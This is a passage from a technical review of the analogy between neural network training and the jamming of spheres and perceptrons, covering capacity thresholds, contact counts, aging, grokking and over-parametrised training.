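A network can have fewer effective parameters than weights, though. If a ReLU unit never activates, its weights have no effect. Even for an active unit, doubling the incoming weights and bias and halving the outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Geiger and colleagues found that with sensible initial weights this rescaling was the only redundancy. It removes one effective parameter per hidden unit, a small share of the total. A badly initialised network that does not transmit its input can behave as if it had a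 single parameter, and can then get stuck however large it is.

Practitioners rarely use the hinge loss, but it performed about as well as the usual cross-entropy loss when Geiger and colleagues retrained a leading image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The error on new images was 3.72% with cross-entropy, and 3.61%, 3.65% and 3.82% in three runs with the hinge loss. The choice of loss does still matter for the physics.

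### The threshold

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues gave random labels to random points on a sphere. They trained networks of about 8,000 weights with two, three or five hidden layers, using up to ten million steps of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. The loss went to zero below α = 2.8 but stayed positive above α = 2.9, with about 0.75 violated constraints per weight. So a network of this size can fit roughly 22,800 random patterns.

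Between the two densities, the runs had not converged when they ended. Much of the scatter came from this slow convergence and disappeared when Geiger and colleagues plotted the contact number against the loss instead of the density. The same method works for packings of spheres.

The threshold depended mildly on the optimiser, just as the jamming density of spheres depends on how they are packed. It is therefore specific to the training procedure, and the true capacity may be higher. Geiger and colleagues interpret this dependence as a sign that networks just above the threshold are stuck in local minima.

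In the experiment, depth made no visible difference when the total number of weights was the same. *From complex to simple* (Yoshino, 2020) instead predicts, from a replica calculation, that the number of random patterns a network can store grows exponentially with depth at fixed width. In this theory, the layers next to the input and output become glassy first, and the glassy regions spread inwards as patterns are added, while the middle of a deep enough network stays liquid. The calculation neglects loops of interactions between layers. It also concerns whether solutions exist, so the networks might have solutions that training does not find.

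Real data move the threshold because they are more regular than random labels. Geiger and colleagues also used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with each image reduced to ten numbers and the digits divided into even and odd. Violated constraints again appeared abruptly, but the networks needed far fewer weights to fit the digits than to fit the same number of random patterns.

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, repeated the test with all 60,000 training images and six hidden layers. They put the threshold at about 0.18 weights per image, or 5.6 images per weight, which is twice the density for random data. They found a similar transition on CIFAR-10.

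The difference between real and random data grew with the size of the training set. Geiger and colleagues could not rule out that the number of weights needed to fit MNIST eventually stops growing. If the labels follow a rule that a network of finite size can represent, a solution exists at any density, so the capacity is infinite. Training may still jam before the network learns the rule. In *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018) expect this to happen when a network gets stuck memorising patterns, with the same critical exponents as for random labels.

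Strictly, a transition is sharp only in the limit of infinite size, and Kerr Winter and Janssen did not vary the size of the network and the data set together because their computations were already at the limit of their resources. Montanari and Urbani (2025) provide some theoretical support for a sharp transition in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*. They used dynamical mean-field theory to study two-layer networks trained on pure noise and found a sharp threshold for gradient flow, but only after replacing the network's outputs with Gaussian random functions that have the same averages and correlations.

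### Fewer contacts than weights

A perceptron with a negative margin jams with one contact per weight. To see why a deep network can jam with fewer, split the Hessian of the loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal H=\sum_{\mu:\,h_\mu<0}\nabla h_\mu\,\nabla h_\mu^{T}\;-\sum_{\mu:\,h_\mu<0}|h_\mu|\,\nabla\nabla h_\mu .$$

As in the perceptron, the first sum adds positive curvature in at most one direction per violated constraint. The second sum depends on the second derivatives of the gaps with respect to the weights. It replaces the perceptron's ν, which at negative margins lowers the curvature in every direction and so makes N contacts necessary.

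In a deep network, the gaps curve upward in some directions in weight space and downward in others. For ReLU networks and random data, Geiger and colleagues argue that half of the eigenvalues of the Hessian's second term are negative and half are positive, and the spectra they measured were symmetric. Contacts are needed only to stabilise the negative half, so c could be as low as 0.5. ReLU networks can be stable with even fewer contacts because their loss has kinks, which can hold the weights at the bottom of a V-shaped valley even if the Hessian is negative there. Kinks accounted for 21% to 25% of the directions, which lowers the bound on c to about 0.25.

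The measured values, about 0.75 for random data and 0.5 for MNIST, lie between this bound and 1. Geiger and colleagues conclude that deep networks are hypostatic and jam like ellipses rather than spheres. At the threshold, about a quarter of the directions in weight space are flat for random data, and about half for MNIST.

Franz, Hwang and Urbani reached a different result, also in September 2018. Their networks had a small number K of hidden units, each receiving a separate part of the input, and training changed only the first layer. They tried three ways of combining the hidden units: multiplying their outputs (the parity machine), adding up smoothly saturating outputs (the soft committee machine), and averaging ReLU outputs. They started with a margin too large to satisfy and lowered it in steps, minimising the loss at each step, until the loss reached zero.

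The parity and ReLU machines jammed isostatically (c = 1) at every density α tested. The committee machine did so only above α ≈ 1.75. Below that, where replica symmetry holds, it was hypostatic (c < 1). The isostatic cases had the same exponents as jammed hard spheres.

With K hidden units, a gap depends on K sums instead of one, so Parisi's equation for the hierarchy of solutions has K dimensions. Near jamming, it reduces to the one-dimensional version that describes the perceptron and spheres, because the critical behaviour comes from patterns very close to the border between satisfied and violated. Close up, this border is nearly flat, so only the distance from it matters. Franz and colleagues had reason to expect a different result, since the solutions of such equations usually depend strongly on the dimension.

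| System | Contacts per weight at jamming | Gap exponent γ | Force exponent θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, κ < 0 | 1 | 0.413 | 0.423 |
| Two-layer machines with fixed output weights, isostatic cases | 1 | about 0.41 | about 0.42 |
| Deep ReLU networks, random data | about 0.75 | about 0.2 | about 0.3 |
| Deep tanh networks, random data | Not given | about 0.16 | about 0.2 |
| Deep ReLU networks, MNIST | about 0.5 | about 0.25 | Too variable to measure |

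Deep networks do not closely match either spheres or ellipses. The stability argument for isostatic states requires γ ≥ 1/(2 + θ). For θ = 0.3 this bound is 0.43, more than twice the measured γ. The measurement does not contradict the argument, which holds only if removing one contact frees exactly one motion, whereas in a hypostatic state many directions are already free. The analogy with ellipses explains the missing contacts, but the solvable models of ellipsoids have no power laws in their gaps or forces.

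The measured exponents may not be the asymptotic ones, since they come from fits over about two decades. In the committee and ReLU machines, Franz and colleagues saw a different power law for gaps between about 0.001 and 1, and the hard-sphere exponent appeared only at smaller gaps. The deep networks might have a similar crossover, but that would not explain why their contact number is below 1.

It is also unclear which difference between the two sets of networks matters. Geiger and colleagues trained every layer, left the lengths of the weight vectors free, and used hidden layers about as wide as the input. Changing these features one at a time would test this directly. Kerr Winter and Janssen confirmed the threshold but did not measure contacts.

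### Aging with and without traps

The comparison of training with glassy dynamics began in 2015 with a different model, when Choromanska and colleagues proposed that the loss of a deep network resembles the energy of a p-spin model, where descent gets stuck far above the deepest minima. A review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, November 2026), points out that this proposal assumes the variables are independent, and that nobody has verified this assumption for practical networks.

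Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues tested the idea in *Comparing Dynamics* (2018) by measuring how far the weights move between a waiting time t_w and a later time t_w + t. They trained four networks, from one with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units to an 18-layer image classifier, on MNIST and two sets of photographs. They used stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate and kept training long after the networks had fitted the data.

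Training went through three stages. The loss hardly changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time while the weights aged. Finally, the loss approached zero and the aging stopped, which never happens in a p-spin model. In this last stage, the weights diffused along the bottom of the landscape, and their movement no longer depended on the waiting time t_w after a correction for the changing strength of the batch noise.

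Aging also appeared in the network with 10,000 hidden units, although networks of this type should have no barriers when they are wide enough. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions. When they cut the hidden layer to 10 units, the loss levelled off above zero and the displacements looked like those of a glass. They conjectured that a phase transition separates an easy, over-parametrised phase from a hard, under-parametrised one. Five years later, *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023) still described the theory of this transition as incomplete.

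Kerr Winter and Janssen made a more controlled comparison on MNIST. They used the hinge loss and replaced batch noise with thermal noise, whose strength they could set. Their small network had 4,830 weights (about 12 images per weight), and their large one had about 26,700 (2.2 images per weight). At low temperature, the small network aged and the large one did not, as the analogy predicts for networks on opposite sides of the threshold. The waiting times spanned less than a factor of ten, too little to determine a law of aging.

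The small network lacked other signs of a glass. Its relaxation time did not diverge at any positive temperature, and its weights never rattled in a cage before moving on. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that the basins of the loss have no typical size, unlike the cages that neighbouring spheres form.

This is stronger evidence against deep networks resembling hard spheres than against their resembling the perceptron, because the perceptron also has no abrupt caging transition at moderately negative margins.

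Even the aging is ambiguous when the loss is cross-entropy. Consider a single weight w with the loss log(1 + e^{−w}), which is convex and has no traps. When w is large, the force is about e^{−w}, so w grows like log t. Between t_w and t_w + t, it moves by

$$\log\frac{t_w+t}{t_w}=\log\left(1+\frac{t}{t_w}\right).$$

The displacement depends only on t/t_w, where t_w is the waiting time, which is the simplest form of aging. A dependence on waiting time therefore does not by itself show that a network is glassy. The hinge loss avoids this problem because its force vanishes once the constraints hold, which makes the results of Kerr Winter and Janssen easier to interpret.

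### Grokking

The same difficulty affects a recent claim about grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but answers new examples correctly only much later. Chan, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (August 2026), using a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network learned to compute (x² + y) mod 67 in 20 runs of 10,000 passes through the data.

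Chan and colleagues copied a partly trained network at time t_w, trained the copies separately with tiny random disturbances, and measured how similar the copies stayed. Copies made at the start drifted apart, then their similarity held roughly steady while the network memorised, and they drifted apart again around the time it generalised. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 passes stayed almost identical for a long time. They interpret this as aging and compare the memorising network to a glass.

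A simpler explanation is that the later copies had hardly moved. The distance the weights travelled in 20 passes dropped from about 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 passes and to about 0.0001 by the end of training. Weak forces on a network that already fits its data could produce this slowdown without any trap.

Randomly swapping about 1% of the weights within each layer whenever the training path became too straight substantially shortened the delay before generalisation. Large random noise had a similar effect. Better solutions were evidently reachable from the memorising network, but training was slow to reach them.

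Unlike a jammed perceptron, the network here already satisfies its constraints. The slow part is the search among solutions for one that generalises, and a jamming threshold does not predict how long that search takes.

### Networks with weights to spare

Most modern networks operate far from the threshold, which may be the most serious objection to the analogy. In *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)*, Urbani (2026) describes them as so heavily over-parametrised that they can fit pure noise. Training would then never approach the threshold, and the critical behaviour there would matter little in practice.

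Geiger and colleagues reply that counting contacts also explains why large networks train easily. In a ReLU network, a local minimum with positive loss needs at least 0.25 violated constraints per weight, so none can form when there are more than four weights per pattern. The argument is not a proof, because it assumes that the share of negative directions stays near one half and that the network transmits its input properly. The bound is also conservative, since training on random data succeeded up to α ≈ 2.8, eleven times the bound of 0.25.

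Huang and Deng cite Nguyen's proof that sufficiently over-parametrised networks with piecewise-linear units, such as ReLU, have no isolated poor minima. In these networks, for any given loss value, all the weights whose loss is no higher form a single connected set.

The analogy thus predicts that over-parametrised training is easy, but it doesn't say which of the many solutions training finds or when. Montanari and Urbani address this for a two-layer network

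$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where each of the m vectors w_i has length 1 and σ is a nonlinear function. They minimise the squared error by gradient flow, with a fixed number of data points per first-layer weight.

Suppose first that the labels are pure noise and that the output weights a_i stay fixed at γ√m. With fewer data points than first-layer weights, gradient flow reaches zero loss if γ is above a threshold and gets stuck at positive loss if γ is below it. This resembles a perceptron, where the length of the weight vector and the margin are also fixed.

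When the output weights can also change and γ starts below the threshold, the first layer quickly settles near the loss at which it would get stuck if γ were fixed. γ then grows over a time proportional to m, and the loss slowly falls as it does, reaching zero when γ reaches the threshold. A perceptron cannot reach a solution this way because its weights cannot grow.

If the labels contain both a signal and noise, and the output weights start small, this separation of time scales lets the network learn the signal before it fits the noise. The network learns the signal within a time that does not depend on m, and the errors on training data and new data fall together. Overfitting begins only after a time of order m, when the output weights have grown enough to fit the noise, so a network twice as wide begins to overfit about twice as late. The error on new data then rises, and the network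 loses the features it had learned.

In this theory, glassy dynamics occurs when a network with small initial output weights trains on pure noise. At times of order √m, each hidden unit moves like a mixed p-spin model. The training error hardly changes during this stage, but the run still ends at zero loss, so a glassy stage does not imply that training will fail.

The calculation relies on the Gaussian approximation, although simulations of real two-layer networks agreed well with it. It also uses the squared loss, so each data point gives an equation, and there are no satisfied inequalities whose gaps could be measured. The calculation supports using dynamical mean-field theory for networks more than it supports the picture of jammed spheres.

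Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, studied networks whose hidden units square their input. The number of hidden units is proportional to the number of inputs, and the number of examples grows as the square of the number of inputs. A second network of the same type generates the labels. For training with a penalty on the weights, they solved the late stage by assuming that it reaches a steady state, an assumption that excludes aging. Simulations agreed with the results. They also derived equations for an aging solution.

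Above a critical width, gradient flow reaches the lowest loss that a network of any width could achieve. Below it, the final loss is higher. Martin and colleagues describe this as trapping, but when they calculate the end states of noisy training in the limit of vanishing noise, they find the same states and identify them as global minima. The higher loss may therefore be the lowest that a narrow network can reach, in which case being under-parametrised does not by itself make training glassy.

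### Where the analogy makes predictions

The analogy also requires a fixed set of patterns that training reuses. Language models are often trained on most of their text only once. Montanari and Urbani note that as long as no example repeats, the errors on training data and new data stay essentially equal, and each step depends only on the current weights and a fresh batch. In a single pass, the memory term in the perceptron's equations has no counterpart, and there is no fixed set of obstacles to jam against. Mean-field methods still work for single-pass training, as Urbani shows for a class of models, but they describe a different problem.

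In text, the same words can have several continuations, so next-word prediction imposes contradictory constraints. No weights can satisfy them all, however large the model is.

Cross-entropy is less of an obstacle to the analogy than single-pass training. Geiger and colleagues found that, on random data, the threshold for correct classification is about the same with cross-entropy as with the hinge loss. But cross-entropy reaches zero only if the weights grow without limit, so the measured threshold depends on when training stops. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects loss landscape and generalization* (2018) notes that limiting the training time blurs the critical behaviour.

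Kerr Winter and Janssen found that adding a penalty on the weights removes the zero-loss region altogether, even for large networks, and that penalised networks age at low temperature.

| Training regime | What the analogy predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, repeated data, near the threshold | Contact number jumps, training slows sharply, constraints change in bursts | Jump and slowdown observed, bursts only conjectured |
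| Hinge loss, repeated data, far below the threshold | Zero loss and no aging | Observed |
| Hinge loss, repeated data, above the threshold | Positive loss and aging | Observed over a short range of times, without cages |
| Cross-entropy, repeated data | Threshold for correct classification that shifts with training time | Observed |
| Penalty on the weights | No zero-loss phase and no jamming threshold | Observed |
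| Each example seen once | No prediction | Not applicable |

The slowdown just below the threshold could be used to test the analogy quantitatively. Hwang and Ikeda's force-balance argument for the perceptron assumes only gradient flow and a loss that decays exponentially at the end of training, so it should carry over to a deep network with a hinge loss. If it does, a single slow direction should set the training time. One could look for this direction in the Hessian of networks like those of Geiger and colleagues, trained with plain gradient descent at densities slightly below 2.8.
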